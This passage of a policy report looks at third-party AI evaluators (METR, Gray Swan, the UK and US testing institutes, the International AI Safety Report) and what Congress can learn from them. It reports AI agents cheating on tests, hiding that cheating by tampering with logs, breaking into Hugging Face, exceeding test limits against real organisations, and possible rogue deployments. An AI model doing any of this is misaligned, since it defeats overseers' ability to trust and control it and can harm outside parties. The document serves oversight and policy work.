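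METR concluded that Anthropic's report was far from adequate, which is some evidence that its staff's friendships at the company don't bias its evaluations. Its conclusions might still have been different without those friendships. Legislators who want to rely on METR could ask a second evaluator, with different ties, to examine the same material.

### Comparing companies

A legislator can't learn from a review of one lab whether its competitors are safer. In early December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of how often AI agents cheat on tasks across 25 scenarios.

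| Model | Company | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

An aide can read this in a minute and write a pointed question to xAI, but should be more careful about ranking the companies, because Google has one model near the top and another at the bottom. Even a low rate can mean a lot of cheating. If 10,000 agents each did one task and cheated as often as GPT-6.2 Astra did in these tests, about 80 would cheat.

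Once a ranking is well known, labs have a reason to train for it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that it is already hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game the labs' alignment benchmarks. Gray Swan may also want to sell to some of the companies it ranks.

Evaluators can test a lab's released models without its permission, but they need permission to test models it uses only internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave that permission. The study examined "rogue deployment", in which AI agents run without the company's knowledge or approval. According to a summary in URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), METR found that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, though not a very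 robust one. xAI did not participate, so an aide can't use this study to learn whether Grok's poor showing extends to xAI's internal models.

### Government evaluators

Government evaluators don't need the labs' money, but they work for the executive branch. The UK AI Security Institute, part of the government's science and technology department, has published findings that embarrassed a lab. On August 4, it reported on cybersecurity tests in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organizations, which Anthropic acknowledges in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

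Nine out of 43 is 21%, but with so few runs the true rate under those conditions could be from about 11% to 35%. A legislator would have the same questions for Anthropic whether the rate was 11% or 35%. British MPs can read the institute's report and question the responsible minister about it, but they can't order the institute to run a test.

The US equivalent, the testing center CAISI, has had a worse year. The administration has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It sits in the Commerce Department and has a budget of $10 million, about an eighth of the British institute's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. One director lost the job within days of starting in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The center has stopped publishing its research, and in August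 members of Congress began asking why.

On October 12, Reuters relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). In November, the Associated Press reported that the White House had asked CAISSI officials to report to it informally. Both stories rely on unnamed officials, but they are consistent with each other.

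Some critics fear that the White House will alter or mute the center's findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISSI more attention and money. Neither outcome would help Congress much. If the center told the president about a dangerous model but published nothing, legislators would depend on the labs as much as before, and perhaps more, since both the administration and the lab would know something that Congress did not.

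Congress could fix part of this by requiring CAISI to send its test results to the relevant committees, in confidence where necessary, and by paying for more tests. CAISI's budget is less than 40% of what Meta alone reported spending on federal lobbying in 2025.

### The International AI Safety Report

Most legislators will never read a test report, so someone has to summarize the evidence for them. The fullest attempt is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published in February. Yoshua Bengio chaired it, more than 30 people wrote it, and over 100 experts contributed. A panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international bodies advised on it. Its list of nominating countries includes China and Britain but not the United States, which may make the report easier for a member of Congress to ignore.

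The report's reviewers included about 30 civil society groups and 18 reviewers from industry, among them the frontier labs Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The writers decided which comments to accept and had full control of the text. Labs can correct technical errors, but they can also press for softer wording, and readers can't tell which happened because the report doesn't attribute its changes. Staff of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, helped run the secretariat. One of the writers works for Apollo Research, which tests models for deception.

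The report makes no policy recommendations, which helps legislators who want facts that both parties might accept but not those who need help drafting legislation. It also covers less than the 2025 edition, which dealt with bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. The new edition concentrates on dangers from the most advanced systems.

An annual report goes out of date quickly. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that coding agents could reliably complete some tasks that would take a programmer about half an hour. By July, OpenAI's agents were spending days hiding evidence that they had cheated on a test. The report also warned that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so evaluators could miss dangerous abilities before release, and this warning has held up better.

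### Evaluators in front of Congress

Evaluators' influence on legislators is easiest to see in hearings. On September 30, a few months after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee held a hearing on "rogue" AI agents. The chairman, Josh Hawley, said Sam Altman had declined an invitation. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that senators heard the details of the hack from Chris Painter, METR's president.

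Painter told senators that OpenAI had started about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity test. About 1,200 joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face. The agents had found ways to cheat on the test and spent days trying to conceal the cheating, partly by interfering with logs. The hack was a side effect of that larger effort. In his written statement, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), Painter argued that policymakers need reliable facts about what people have observed AI systems do.

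Legislators can also ask follow-up questions at a hearing, which they can't do with a report. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, how long it would be before AI systems communicated in a form that people could no longer clearly follow. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn said. He also recommended independent evaluations throughout a model's development, which may be good advice but would create work for companies like his.

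The testimony probably did more to help senators who were already worried than to change anyone's mind. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley used the hearing to promote a forthcoming bill that would make technology companies liable for attacks by their agents. He had proposed a federal testing program the year before. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, wanted stronger safeguards but still argued that China would not pause if America did.

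Evaluators' private briefings and influence on bill text are as hard to trace as the labs'. Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, raised the further problem that companies may never report many of the incidents. Painter could describe the Hugging Face hack because it had come to light.

### Legal routes to access

In the EU, evaluators' access doesn't always depend on a lab's goodwill. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model, or appoint independent experts to do so, and can demand access to the model and its source code. The Commission can use this power when a developer's documents are not enough to establish whether the developer is complying, or to investigate a serious risk to the EU as a whole. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

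Of the US bills of late 2026, Schiff's MONITOR Act has the simplest way of pressing developers to admit evaluators, since a developer that kept them out could not get approval to release an advanced model. This pressure is weaker for models the developer never plans to release. The SAFE AI Act's government evaluators could examine those models too, and would be harder to mislead because they would work inside the companies. The revised FRONTIER Act would leave testing to licensed private bodies.

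That raises the question of who chooses the evaluators. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes a voluntary system. The government would authorize several competing evaluators, and labs that joined would get protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Competition could produce better and faster methods of checking. But a lab that can pick its own evaluator has a reason to pick a lenient one, so the proposal depends on the government to withdraw authorization from evaluators that compete by being lax. Assigning evaluators to labs at random would remove the incentive more directly, but some expertise would be lost.

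All of these routes lead to a regulator or another part of the executive. In Europe, members of Parliament would still depend on what the Commission chose to share. An American bill could include a short clause requiring that each evaluation go to the committees that oversee AI, with a confidential annex for details that would help attackers. Congress can also investigate for itself, and a subpoena would have been harder for Altman to refuse than Hawley's invitation. Toh (2026), in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, wants government to examine the systemic failures behind the incidents as a basis for regulation.

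### Objections to outside evaluation

Evaluators need funding and have to compete with labs for the same engineers. The British institute's budget is about $80 million a year, a significant expense for a legislature but a small one for a frontier lab. If labs had to pay a fee to the government, which then chose the evaluators, taxpayers would not have to fund the work and labs would not be hiring their own examiners.

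Labs also have real trade secrets. A description of how a company trains its models could save a competitor months of work. METR's November terms show that a lab can protect such details while telling readers that something is missing. The argument for secrecy is weaker for test results, because a competitor can do little with the fact that a model cheated in 4% of runs.

Security is the more serious objection. Outside testers need powerful models, sometimes with the safeguards turned off, and each organization with access is another target for thieves. The tests themselves can also do harm. The British institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, which was its standard practice at the time, but it no longer does this by default in cybersecurity tests. All four break-ins that Anthropic disclosed by September happened in tests built by one outside partner, after a mistake connected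 Claude to the open internet. These failures are a good reason to license evaluators and inspect their test environments, but a poor reason to leave the tests to the labs, since Anthropic was running the misconfigured tests and missed one of the break-ins in its first search.

Evaluators also concentrate on dangers they know how to measure. METR's pilot left out the ways AI might weaken human control indirectly, and its autumn reviews of Anthropic covered misalignment and automated research. A legislator who read only those reviews would have missed what The Next Web thought was the most serious disclosure in the same risk report, which was in a separate section on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had run 133 million chats with contractors without the filters that are supposed to stop its models from helping to build such weapons.

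Evaluators could measure some neglected risks if they had different data. A lab's usage records might show whether people are giving AI more of their work or spending more hours a day with a chatbot, and an evaluator with access to them could study job loss, deskilling or addiction. Few evaluators now have a reason to ask for those records, because the labs, foundations and governments that support them are mostly worried about catastrophe. A committee that cared about the other risks would have to request the studies and probably pay for them.
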